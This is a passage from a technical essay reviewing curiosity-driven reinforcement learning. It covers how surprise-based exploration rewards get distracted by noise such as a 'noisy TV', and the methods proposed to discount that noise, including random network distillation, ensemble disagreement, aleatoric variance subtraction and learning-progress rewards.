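A car driven by someone else can run the agent over, but the encoder may drop it along with the leaves, because its position gives little information about which action the agent has just taken.

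Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze built from the video game Doom, where the agent's only extrinsic reward was +1 for finding a vest. When it started about 350 steps from the vest, the agent with the module reached a perfect score in 66% of runs. An agent without curiosity and one whose curiosity was based on predicting raw pixels never succeeded. Pathak and colleagues then moved the start somewhat closer and replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with the module still reached a perfect score, but the pixel-predicting agent struggled, although it had succeeded from the same starting point without the noise.

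This is good evidence that the features filter out noise, but the noisy patch stayed in view wherever the agent went, so the agent could not approach it or walk away from it. The test therefore measured whether noise drowns out a useful reward, but not whether noise would draw the agent away from the task.

### Fifty-four environments and no score

The following year the same group joined researchers at OpenAI to test curiosity without any extrinsic reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a version of Pong in which the agent played both sides, and two mazes. The reward was the surprisal of the next observation's features, computed as squared prediction error.

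The researchers also hid the end-of-game signal from the agents. An agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive can score well at Breakout, so the signal would have leaked information about the task. Without it, the agents treated dying like any other transition. Dying usually earned little curiosity reward because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

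Burda and colleagues compared four sets of features. The first was the raw pixels. The second came from the encoder of Pathak and colleagues, which was trained by guessing actions. The third came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a short code and reconstruct them from it. The fourth came from an untrained network with random weights. They wanted features that were compact enough to predict, contained everything important, and stayed stable during training, because otherwise the reward would be unstable. None of the four clearly had all of these properties.

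Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The autoencoder did no better than the random network and was somewhat unstable. The agent with action-guessing features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and the agent with random features did so in 70%, which is surprising for an untrained network. The action-guessing features seemed to transfer better to new Mario levels. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, a Mario agent with random features discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses without being rewarded for any of this.

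Random play is a low standard, however, and the curious agents failed to beat it in at least a quarter of the games. In a few, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse than random play.

### Adding the television

Burda and colleagues did not see agents getting stuck on noise in these games, so they built an environment where it could happen. Their maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received +1 for reaching the goal. An agent trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. When they added a curiosity reward, using either action-guessing or random features, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

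They then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent learned drastically more slowly with both kinds of features, though in some long runs it eventually reached the goal consistently.

Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the television keeps surprising the agent. Even after seeing every show on every channel, the agent can't predict which channel will come up next. If there are 30 equally likely channels, each press carries 4.9 bits of surprisal, no matter how long the agent has been watching.

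The television therefore still attracts an agent that recovers, but something else must have been more rewarding. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz in *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* that agents sometimes got away when their surroundings seemed more interesting than the next thing on the screen. The maze offered unexplored rooms and a reward at the goal, which would draw an agent back once it had found it. In a maze with no goal, every room would eventually become familiar and the agent would probably stay at the television.

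The remote control defeats the defence against leaves. When the picture on the screen changes, the agent has very likely just pressed the button, so the picture helps in guessing the action. To recognise a press by comparing the features before and after it, the encoder needs features that differ between channels. The forward model then has to predict those features, but it can't, because the button picks the channel at random. Pathak and colleagues had assumed that whatever an agent controls is worth being curious about. But the agent controls only when the channel changes, not what comes on, and their features can't separate the two. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) calls this a vulnerability to action-dependent noisy televisions.

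The maze experiment lacks a control for the television's other effects. The television also gives the agent's networks more to process, and the extra button adds another useless action to try, so some of the slowdown might have nothing to do with curiosity. Testing an agent without curiosity would normally measure that part of the slowdown, but in this maze such an agent scored zero even without the television, so there was no progress to slow down.

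Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) ran such a control in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. Their agents searched a different maze, with a television covering the lower right quarter of their view. When a button changed the static, the score of an agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module fell from 23.8 to 7.6. An agent with no curiosity lost slightly more, falling from 27.0 to 9.8, so most of the damage came from having a quarter of the view filled with static. When the static changed by itself, which the module's features should ignore, the curious agent scored 7.7, no better than with the button. That fits poorly with the perfect score that Pathak and colleagues reported under similar noise, though the mazes and learning algorithms differed.

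Savinov and colleagues have stronger evidence from a maze without an added television. In the standard version of the maze, the agent has a gadget that fires at walls. With no task reward, the curious agent learned to fire it repeatedly, since each shot changed the view in a way the agent could not predict. It scored 72 on a measure of how much of the maze an agent covered, while an agent that received no reward, and so learned nothing, scored 191. Without the gadget, the curious agent scored 87 and the unrewarded agent scored 217. The curious agent tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures, probably because a small movement there changes the whole view.

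Savinov and Lillicrap point out that the result of a shot should be predictable in theory, so the marks on the wall are not noise. But predicting the result apparently takes more knowledge of physics than the agent has. Schmidhuber had conceded this kind of failure in 2005, where a predictor is too weak for a perfectly regular world.

Their own remedy was to stop using prediction. The agent keeps a memory of what it has seen during the current episode and rewards itself only for observations that would take more than a few steps to reach from anything in the memory. A new channel is always one step away from the old one, so changing channels earns little reward. This agent scored 475 for coverage, well above random behaviour, although a television lowered its scores too.

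### Predicting a random network

Two months after the maze experiment, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took a different approach. They listed four reasons why a prediction error might be high:

1. The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
2. The thing it predicts is random.
3. The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple for the task.
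4. Training has failed to find the best predictor that the network could represent.

Prediction error is a reason to explore only when it comes from a lack of examples. The television causes error because it is random, and the shots at the wall seem to cause it because the predictor is too simple. Burda and colleagues agreed that learning progress would avoid both problems, but thought it would take too much computation at scale. They looked instead for a prediction task that had neither problem.

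Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. It turns each image into a list of numbers that mean nothing but are always the same for the same image. The predictor network f̂ trains on the images that the agent encounters and learns to reproduce the target's output. The reward for observing x is

reward(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

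In random network distillation, the predictor receives each observation after it arrives, so the agent does not have to forecast anything. If the agent flips a fair coin, a forward model has to predict how it will land and will always be wrong half the time. The predictor only has to reproduce the target's response to the side it sees. After enough flips it can do this for both sides, and the coin no longer produces a reward. The same happens with a television that shows 30 fixed pictures. In effect, random network distillation uses prediction error to measure novelty.

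The target's output is never random, which removes the second cause of error. The predictor can have the same architecture as the target, so it can match the target exactly, which removes the third. The fourth remains, and the method partly depends on it. A perfect learner might work out the target network from a limited set of images, predict its output everywhere, and have no curiosity left for places it had never seen. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on images of zeros mixed with varying numbers of some other digit, then tested it on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training did not generalise so well that the error vanished on unfamiliar digits. But *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that the rate at which the reward fades with repeated visits depends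 on how the network happens to learn, and does not clearly correspond to a count of visits.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a post about both studies, left out the fourth cause and overstated the result by declaring the method immune to the noisy-TV problem. A screen of 10,000 random black or white pixels has 2^10,000 possible frames and will never repeat one, so the method's immunity depends on whether the predictor treats one frame of static as similar to the next. In an experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), it did not. The static gave the predictor an endless supply of new inputs, and the method failed in much the same way as raw prediction error. The method handles a remote control with a limited number of channels, but real static can still trap the agent.

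### A noisy television inside a game

To compare the new reward with the old one fairly, Burda and colleagues built a second agent that was identical except for its prediction task. It had to predict the random features of the *next* observation from the current observation and the action. They ran both agents on six Atari games in which reward is hard to find, along with an agent that had no intrinsic reward. The average final scores were:

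| Game | Random network distillation | Forward prediction error | No curiosity | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

Montezuma's Revenge is a game of 24 rooms per level, full of traps, keys and locked doors. The agent rewarded for forward prediction error did much worse there than the agent with no curiosity, and Burda and colleagues found it moving back and forth between two rooms. The game is deterministic, but they had followed a common precaution called sticky actions, in which the controller sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of performing the new one. This stops an agent from memorising a fixed sequence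 of moves. It also meant that an agent near a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through. Because the two rooms look quite different, the agent kept earning reward for prediction errors there, as it would from a noisy television.

I think this result is more telling than the maze, because nobody designed it. The researchers had expected curiosity to do well in such a deterministic game, and the noise came from a precaution they took for an unrelated reason.

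The agent with random network distillation often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still describes the method as strong for exploration. But once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations remain novel to an agent because they are hard to get into and survive, and so stay rare in its experience.

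### Why surprise did well in most games

Noise can ruin a surprise-seeking agent, yet agents rewarded only for surprise learned to play many games. Part of the reason is that expected surprisal equals noise plus expected information gain. If the noise is the same everywhere, expected surprisal and expected information gain differ only by a constant, which is zero when there is no noise, so they rank an agent's options in the same order. Surprise misleads an agent about where to go only when some places are noisier than others, and most Atari games have few sources of randomness.

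The other reason a curious agent scores well is that people designed the games. Burda and colleagues point out that designers arrange levels to lead players through new things, so an agent that pursues the unfamiliar tends to make progress. In Mario, new scenery lies further along the level. In Breakout, each hit on the bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, and losing resets the wall to a pattern the agent knows. If designers succeed by holding human curiosity, they have already put the surprises where there is something to learn, and an agent's good score is partly due to their work.

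Sometimes the match was a coincidence. The agent that played Bowling did better than agents trained on the score, and OpenAI thinks it was attracted by the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. In Pong, the agent tried to prolong rallies instead of winning. When it controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, which began to cycle through background colours at random.

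A surprise reward also adds little when a task is already easy. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared exploration methods on a set of Atari games, many of which have easily found rewards. On that set, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation only matched an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions.

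Surprise is easy to compute and is often a good enough working rule for building curious machines, provided that the designer knows where the noise is. That is a reasonable expectation in a deterministic game, although the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge shows how easily a designer can be wrong. A robot outdoors would encounter noise from leaves, waterfalls and traffic that a designer couldn't remove.

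Savinov and colleagues ask whether the agent in front of the television is curious and answer "maybe", objecting only that changing channels is not a way to find the goal. They add that people might accept such behaviour in intelligent creatures, and some adults do keep returning to a source of randomness in the laboratory. An engineer can reject surprise as a reward because the agent never reached the goal, but curiosity doesn't need a goal, so that failure alone can't settle how to define curiosity.

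## Agents that estimate noise and discount it

Expected surprisal is noise plus expected information gain, so an agent that knew how much of its surprisal was noise could subtract the noise and be curious about the rest. No agent knows this in advance, but between 2016 and 2022 researchers built several that estimate it. Some estimate the information gain from the agent's uncertainty about its world model, while others estimate the noise and subtract it from the prediction error. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added proofs and harder tests, but an agent can still mistake its own ignorance for noise.

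### Information gain over a network's weights

Information gain is a change in beliefs, and an ordinary neural network has no obvious beliefs to change. Each of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, has a single value. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, gave their agent a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a bell curve. The centre μ is the agent's best guess at the weight, and the width σ is how unsure it is. At every step:

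1. The agent acts and observes what follows.
2. It works out how learning from that observation would change the bell curves.
3. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new curves from the old, summed over all the weights.
4. It divides the result by the median of recent divergences, multiplies it by a constant and adds it to the extrinsic reward.

If one weight's curve changes from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, the divergence is

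½ [ (σ′/σ)² − 1 − ln(σ′/σ)² + (μ′ − μ)²/σ² ]

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). A shift of the centre by one full width is worth 0.72 bits, while a shift by a tenth of a width is worth only 0.007. If a weight is in effect the average of n noisy observations, the next observation typically moves its centre by about 1/√n of its width. That yields roughly 0.72/n bits, the same rate at which interest in the mystery coin died away.

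Houthooft and colleagues also connect their reward to Schmidhuber's compression progress. If the bell curves matched the agent's ideal beliefs exactly, compression progress would equal the same divergence with its two distributions swapped. They tried both versions and found no significant difference.

They tested the agent on three simulated control tasks that rewarded only success, such as getting a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never succeeded, and agents with a prediction-error reward also did poorly. The agent that sought information succeeded in most cases. The results show that information gain is a good guide to exploration, but they don't show whether it resists noise, because none of the tasks had a noisy television.

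A proof that it does came nine years later. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that information gain falls to zero as data accumulate, provided that the noise has the same variance everywhere and the agent's initial beliefs don't exclude the truth. Prediction error carries no such guarantee. But the fall can be slow. In one class of models, they prove a rate of

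n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of dimensions that describe the agent's situation and action, and α is how smoothly outcomes vary with them. With α = 1 and two dimensions, halving the reward takes 16 times as much data. With ten dimensions it takes 4,096 times as much. These figures are for an agent that collects data passively, and one that chooses its data well may do better. The proof also concerns the raw information gain. VIME's division by the median keeps the reward for a typical observation from fading at all, so that only the differences between observations matter.

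### Disagreement between models

VIME's agent finds out how informative an action was only after taking it. An agent that plans needs the expected information gain beforehand. Caron and colleagues show that it can get this from an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. If each model represents one hypothesis about the world, the expected information gain measures how much the models' predictions differ.

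Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, built an agent on this idea. It has five forward models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward for taking action a in state s is the variance of their predictions:

reward(s, a) = (1/K) Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here f_k is the prediction of model k, f̄ is the average prediction, and K is the number of models. The models have had no data from unfamiliar places, so their predictions differ there and the reward is high.

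At a noise source, the models come to agree on the average. Suppose that pressing a button produces a random number with variance σ² = 4. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the mean of the numbers it has trained on. Each model trains on a different sample, so after n presses their predictions have a variance of about σ²/n. Their disagreement, measured by this variance, falls from about 0.4 after 10 presses to 0.04 after 100 and 0.004 after 1,000, while the squared prediction error stays at about 4.

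So the noise distracts the agent at first. If the models disagree by 0.1 about an unexplored corridor, the agent prefers the button for the first 40 presses. With a noise variance of 400, it would prefer the button for the first 4,000. This is a fault in the measure, because the agent learns only roughly 0.72/n bits about the average from each press, no matter how large the variance is. To turn disagreement into information gain, the agent would have to estimate the variance of the noise and divide the disagreement by it.

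Some of the distraction comes from giving the models different data. In a second exercise from EPFL, the models share all their data and differ only in their initial guesses. Their disagreement then falls as 1/(n + 1)² and doesn't depend on the noise. Pathak and colleagues used different samples to keep their models diverse, but this also makes the models disagree about noise for longer.

The calculation also assumes that the agent presses the button n times in the same situation, but static never repeats a frame. If the models receive the current frame as input, every situation is new, and their predictions of the next frame will agree only if they have learned to ignore the current one.

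Pathak and colleagues first tested the reward on pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher after the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero after both. In the maze with the television, the agent that sought disagreement did better than one that sought prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well. The agent that sought disagreement also did better in Atari games with sticky actions.

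They then tested the reward on a real robot arm with objects on a table in front of it. The arm interacted with unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm rewarded for prediction error. The two curious arms also used different learning methods, so the difference in reward may not explain the whole gap between them. Disagreement doesn't depend on the next observation, so the arm rewarded for disagreement could calculate directly how to change its actions to increase the reward, while the other had to learn by trial and error.

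Pathak and colleagues also discuss a robot that handles a bunch of keys. How the keys fall isn't random, but it is too hard to predict, so a robot that seeks prediction error may play with them indefinitely. A robot that seeks disagreement would probably stop once all its models predicted the same average outcome. It would stop in the same way on a pattern that a better model could have learned.

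In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), an agent called Plan2Explore plans by simulating sequences of actions in its world model, and learns to choose those that lead to the most disagreement. It can therefore head for a place it has never been if it predicts it will learn something there. A version that couldn't plan more than one step beyond its past experience did worse.

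The agent first explored without a task. Sekar and colleagues then gave it one, which it had to learn entirely in imagination, using the world model it had built. Across 20 simulated control tasks, it almost matched an agent that had received the task's reward throughout. An agent that had only practised running forward with a simulated cheetah could not make it run backward or flip over, but Plan2Explore could do all of these. These results are good evidence for seeking information when nobody yet knows what the agent will need to do. Sekar and colleagues didn't add any noise, however, so the results don't show how well the agent copes with it. Their derivation of disagreement from information gain also assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, in which case ranking the agent's options by surprisal would have given the same order.

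Caron and colleagues illustrate why the assumption matters with an ensemble trained to predict a curve from noisy data. When the noise was the same everywhere, entropy and expected information gain were both high where the ensemble lacked data. When they made the middle of the curve noisier, entropy peaked there even though the ensemble had plenty of data for it, while expected information gain there stayed low.

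### Subtracting a predicted variance

An ensemble needs several models. Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues, in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, make do with one. In their aleatoric mapping agents, a single network predicts both the next observation and the variance of that prediction. The reward is

reward = squared error − λ × predicted variance

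where λ sets how much of the variance to subtract. With λ = 1:

- **Noise with variance 4, fully learned.** The squared error averages 4 and the predicted variance is 4, so the average reward is 0.
- **A transition the agent has not learned.** If the error is 3 and the predicted variance is 1, the reward is 9 − 1 = 8.
- **The same transition after the variance estimate has grown to 9.** The reward is 9 − 9 = 0. The agent still doesn't understand the transition, but it is no longer curious about it.

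The last case could easily happen, because of how the network learns to predict variance. For each predicted quantity, training minimises

loss = squared error / v + b × ln v

where v is the predicted variance and b is a constant. Raising v reduces the first term but increases the second, and the best compromise is v = average squared error / b. With b = 1, the network does best to predict a variance equal to its average squared error, whatever causes the error. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a random outcome from one that the network has failed to learn.

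The method must therefore depend on timing. When the agent meets something new, its error is large and its variance estimate is still low, so it gets a reward. If it learns quickly, the error falls before the estimate rises. If the pattern takes a long time to learn, the estimate may rise first, which shrinks the reward and leads the agent to collect less of the data that could have corrected the estimate.

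Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested their agent in a simple grid world of four or six rooms, where one useless action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. This noise barely affected their agent, but it made an agent seeking raw prediction error visit far fewer states. Random network distillation also did badly, while an agent with an ensemble did well.

The ensemble did less well in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs. This action trapped all four rival methods (raw prediction error, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation and the ensemble), and only the aleatoric mapping agent kept exploring. In Mario, the ensemble did even worse when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels. They suggest that ensembles and random network distillation fail when the trap contains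 many novel states, as it does with random pixels.

Without the television, the aleatoric mapping agent did worse than both random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, probably because it predicted raw pixels instead of features.

The researchers also tried different values of b. The table gives the number of new states the agent found in the grid world (with λ = 1) and the furthest distance it reached in Mario (with λ = 2).

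| b | Best variance estimate | Grid world | Grid world with TV | Mario | Mario with TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 × squared error | 100 | 92 | 598 | 641 |
| 1 | 1 × squared error | 85 | 5 | 616 | 715 |
| 10 | 0.1 × squared error | 44 | 3 | 1,092 | 451 |

With b = 10, the agent subtracts too little and gets stuck watching the television in both environments. When Mario had no television, the agent went further with this setting than with any other, which suggests that discounting noise makes it perform worse in a world with little noise. Small differences in the Mario results probably mean little, since at two of the settings the agent went further with the television than without it.

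The grid-world result for b = 1 is more surprising, because in theory the variance estimate should have been exactly right. Mavor-Parker and colleagues think the sparse observations in the grid world made the network tend to underestimate the variance. Another possible reason is that they limited rewards there to the range from 0 to 1, so negative rewards could not cancel positive ones as they do in Schmidhuber's 1991 design. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance 4, replacing negative rewards with zero raises the average reward from 0 to about 1.9, before the upper limit of 1 is applied. Setting b = 0.1 would hide the problem by making the agent overestimate the variance tenfold.

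They also found that the Atari game Bank Heist has its own equivalent of a noisy television. The player drives around a maze robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. An agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. Subtracting the predicted variance stopped this behavior. An aleatoric mapping agent that predicted pixels explored well in four of its five runs, partly because it never robbed a bank and so the police left it alone, but it stopped exploring in the fifth.

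### Mislabelled photographs

A similar problem arises in training image classifiers. One way to speed up training is to concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, those whose labels have the highest surprisal for the model. But photographs from the web are often mislabelled, and a wrong label has high surprisal as long as the model classifies the picture correctly.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, subtract an estimate of the noise. They first train a small second model on held-out data, a set of examples that they keep apart from the main training data. They then score each example by its reducible holdout loss:

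score = loss of the model in training − loss of the held-out model

If a photograph of a shirt has the label "dress", nothing in the held-out data helps to predict that label, so the held-out model and the model in training both have a high loss, and the score is low. An example the model in training has already learned also scores low, because there is little loss left to reduce. The score is high when the loss is low for the held-out model but high for the model in training. At each step, the method draws a large random batch and trains on the tenth with the highest scores.

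Unlike the variance estimate of an aleatoric mapping agent, the held-out loss comes from a separate model trained on different examples, so the noise estimate doesn't rise when the main model has learned little.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on Clothing-1M, a collection of over a million images of clothing from the web with many wrong labels. Training on random examples took 30 passes through the data to reach 69% accuracy, and reducible holdout loss took 2. The final accuracies were:

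- 72% with reducible holdout loss
- 70% with random examples
- 65% with the highest-loss examples
- 48% with the examples that the held-out model found easiest

The last figure shows that avoiding noise isn't enough. Like a robot in a dark room, a model that trains only on easy, clean examples gains little, because it has already learned them.

They also ran a controlled test with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With clean labels, choosing the highest-loss examples gave a final accuracy of 90%. When they corrupted 10% of the labels, accuracy fell to 28%. Choosing examples by reducible holdout loss gave 91% in both cases.

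On Clothing-1M, the method needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random selection, but Mindermann and colleagues measured only a 2.7-fold saving in computation when they included training the held-out model. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists the extra computation: training that model, running it once over the whole training set, and scoring every batch before choosing from it.

The held-out model can also be wrong about what is noise. It was only 62% accurate on Clothing-1M, so it must have given a high loss to many correct labels that a stronger model could learn. Mindermann and colleagues found that weak held-out models still worked well, but also warned that the method could neglect rare groups, which have few examples in the held-out data.

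The need for held-out data would be a more serious problem for a curious agent. A classifier's designer can set aside a random tenth of the data before training, but an agent exploring a maze has no data from rooms it has never entered, and those are the rooms where it most needs to know whether there is anything to learn. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) brings the idea back to reinforcement learning, but uses it to choose among experiences the agent has already had, where this problem matters less.

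### Telling noise from ignorance

Subtraction is still common. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) compares several ways of separating the two kinds of uncertainty, and one of the main ones calculates epistemic uncertainty by subtracting aleatoric uncertainty from the total. When the noise is large, a small error in estimating it can greatly change the result. If the total is 5 and the noise is 4, there is 1 left to learn, but an agent that overestimates the noise by an eighth, at 4.5, will calculate only 0.5.

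The same study also uses methods that do not subtract. In one, an example has high epistemic uncertainty if it is far from every known example, and high aleatoric uncertainty if its nearest neighbours have conflicting labels. For a curious agent, this distance would be a kind of novelty, and a new frame of static can be far from every earlier frame.

The best recent evidence for ensembles comes from Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026). *CIG* compared seven intrinsic rewards using the same world model, so that differences in performance came from the reward. In three grid-world tasks with a television that the agent could control, five of the seven almost never succeeded, including random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Only Plan2Explore and the paper's own method continued to succeed, and both reward disagreement. A hybrid that multiplied disagreement by a measure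 of novelty was among the five that failed.

Their method improves on Plan2Explore in two ways. If an imagined route passes the same puzzling corner several times, the agent gets full credit only once, because later visits would mostly repeat what it learned from the first. The method also estimates the noise from the errors that the ensemble still makes on its training data, and disagreements that are small relative to this estimate have little effect. But it uses a single estimate for the whole environment, so it can't adjust for one room that is noisier than the rest.

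Joseph and colleagues overstate the case when they say that both methods are immune to the television "by construction" because disagreement vanishes where outcomes are random. It vanishes only after the models have seen enough data. In one of the paper's own tests, a simulated four-legged robot explored a maze, and Plan2Explore covered less ground when there was a television, while the paper's method kept nearly all of its coverage. Together with the results from Mario, this suggests that ensembles resist noise well when the models can quickly learn its average, and less well when the noise is complex and varied.

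No recent result shows that networks can reliably separate noise from ignorance, and the shrinking noise estimates that Wimmer and colleagues found suggest that networks often can't.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* points out that the split is a modelling convention and not a property of the data, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and what it observes. For example, suppose somebody draws cards from a shuffled pack in which each card has a tiny mark on its back. The draws are random to an agent whose camera is too coarse to show the marks. If it trains five models on thousands of draws, they will all predict the same average. Its noise estimate is correct for that camera, but if it therefore stops looking at the cards, it will never move close enough to see the marks.

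## Agents rewarded for improving their predictions

Rewarding an agent for improvement doesn't require estimating how much of its error is noise, because the noise is the same before and after it learns. But the obvious way to measure improvement, subtracting the agent's average error now from its average error a minute ago, can reward it when it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* describes a robot that first tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind, then turns to a white wall and tries to predict whether the wall's colour will change. Under this measure, the robot earns a large reward just for turning its head, because the wall is easier to predict than the leaf.

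Suppose a robot's prediction error is 5 when it looks at the leaf and 0 when it looks at the wall. Turning to the wall adds 5 to its reward, and turning back subtracts 5 if increases in error are penalized. The robot then does best to turn to the wall once and keep staring at it, which is the dark room problem again. If only decreases in error count, the robot can turn back and forth forever, gaining 5 each time it turns to the wall. Learning gives much less reward, since practice that lowers an error from 5 to 1 over 400 steps yields an average of only 0.01 per step.

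In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) explain that earlier systems did not show this problem because their designers had tested them on robots with only one kind of activity, such as moving the head and predicting where bright points would appear. A robot that can also grip objects and call to other robots would compare its errors at gripping with its errors at calling. Oudeyer and his colleagues expected such a robot to concentrate on switching between activities.

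### Testing on the same observation

In 1991, Schmidhuber addressed this problem by comparing errors in the same situation. In the simplest version, the agent measures its error on an observation, updates its model on that observation, measures the error again and takes the difference as its reward. Schmidhuber's own system instead used changes in a learned estimate of the error. The leaf and the wall are no longer a problem because the agent never compares its error on one with its error on the other.

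But this simple form has trouble with noise. Suppose the model predicts m, observes x and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards x. Its error on x falls from |x − m| to 0.9 |x − m|, so

reward = 0.1 × |x − m|

Suppose an agent's reward is the drop in its prediction error on an observation after learning from it. If each update removes a tenth of the error, the reward is a tenth of the error, whatever caused it. For a pixel that is 0 or 1 at random, a prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 before the update and 0.45 after it, so the agent gets a reward of 0.05, and it averages the same reward for every later frame of static. Each update improves the model's prediction of the frame it has just seen but doesn't help it predict the next one. To measure progress fairly, an agent has to test its model on something other than the observation it has just learned from.

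Oudeyer and colleagues raise the related objection that comparing a learner's error on an experience before and after learning from it works only for slow learners. A learner that memorises each experience at once has no error left on it afterwards, so its apparent progress equals its whole initial error. They add that a comparison based on a single experience is sensitive to chance.

### Splitting experience into regions

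Their own system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, lets the robot work out which situations are similar enough to compare. The robot records each experience as a list of numbers representing what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.

1. The robot begins with a single region that contains all its experiences.
2. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences, the robot cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or action. It chooses the cut that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
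3. Each region has its own predictor, which trains only on that region's experiences, and its own list of past errors.
4. Progress in a region is the fall in its smoothed error. Typically, the robot averages about 25 recent errors and compares this with the same average 15 predictions earlier.
5. The robot usually chooses the action that it expects to bring the most progress, judging by recent progress in the region where the action falls. It sometimes acts at random, so that it can discover progress elsewhere.

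A region's list grows only when the robot acts in that region, so turning from the leaf to the wall doesn't count as progress in either. Averaging also limits how much reward the robot can get by luck. If the errors at the leaf have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two single errors has a standard deviation of 1.4, but the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of only about 0.2.

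The leaf-and-wall mistake can still occur early, when the leaf and the wall share a region. The cutting rule should tend to separate them, since the robot sees such different things at each. Smaller regions make comparisons fairer, but each list then grows more slowly, so the robot takes longer to detect its own progress.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested the system on a real four-legged robot on a baby's play mat (described in Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016, *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*). The robot could turn its head, bite, swing a leg and make sounds. It was near a toy elephant that it could bite, a hanging toy that it could hit, and a second robot that imitated its sounds if it looked at that robot while making them. It typically began with random movements, then tried all kinds of actions on the objects, and then settled on the actions that suited each object. It learned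 to push or grasp objects and to have simple vocal exchanges with the other robot. Some runs went differently, and a few stages came in the reverse order.

In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues stress that nobody designed this sequence from easy activities to harder ones. A reward for progress produces it because the robot's predictions improve first on easy activities, and once they stop improving, harder activities offer more progress. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for prediction errors might instead keep running into walls, because in practice it can't predict how it will bounce.

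The 2016 chapter proposes that human brains also reward learning progress. An infant would be more interested in how its arm moves its hand than in a wall, which is too easy to predict, or in the colour of the next car to pass the window, which it can't learn to predict. Earlier psychologists had suggested that people prefer an intermediate level of novelty, but had trouble saying what counts as intermediate. People who seek progress will often choose things of intermediate difficulty without having to measure it.

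### Learning Progress Monitoring

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues still thought nobody had a tractable way to measure learning progress. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity suits a robot whose sensors report a few summary values, such as whether something is in its mouth. With a camera image, each cut would depend on a single pixel, which rarely distinguishes a leaf from a wall.

Zhibo Hou, Zhiyu An and Wan Du, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace the regions with a neural network. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The error model receives the same input and predicts how wrong an earlier version of the dynamics model would have been. Both work with the logarithm of the error:

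ε = ln(mean squared error of the predicted image)

reward = earlier ε expected by the error model − present ε

The agent works in cycles:

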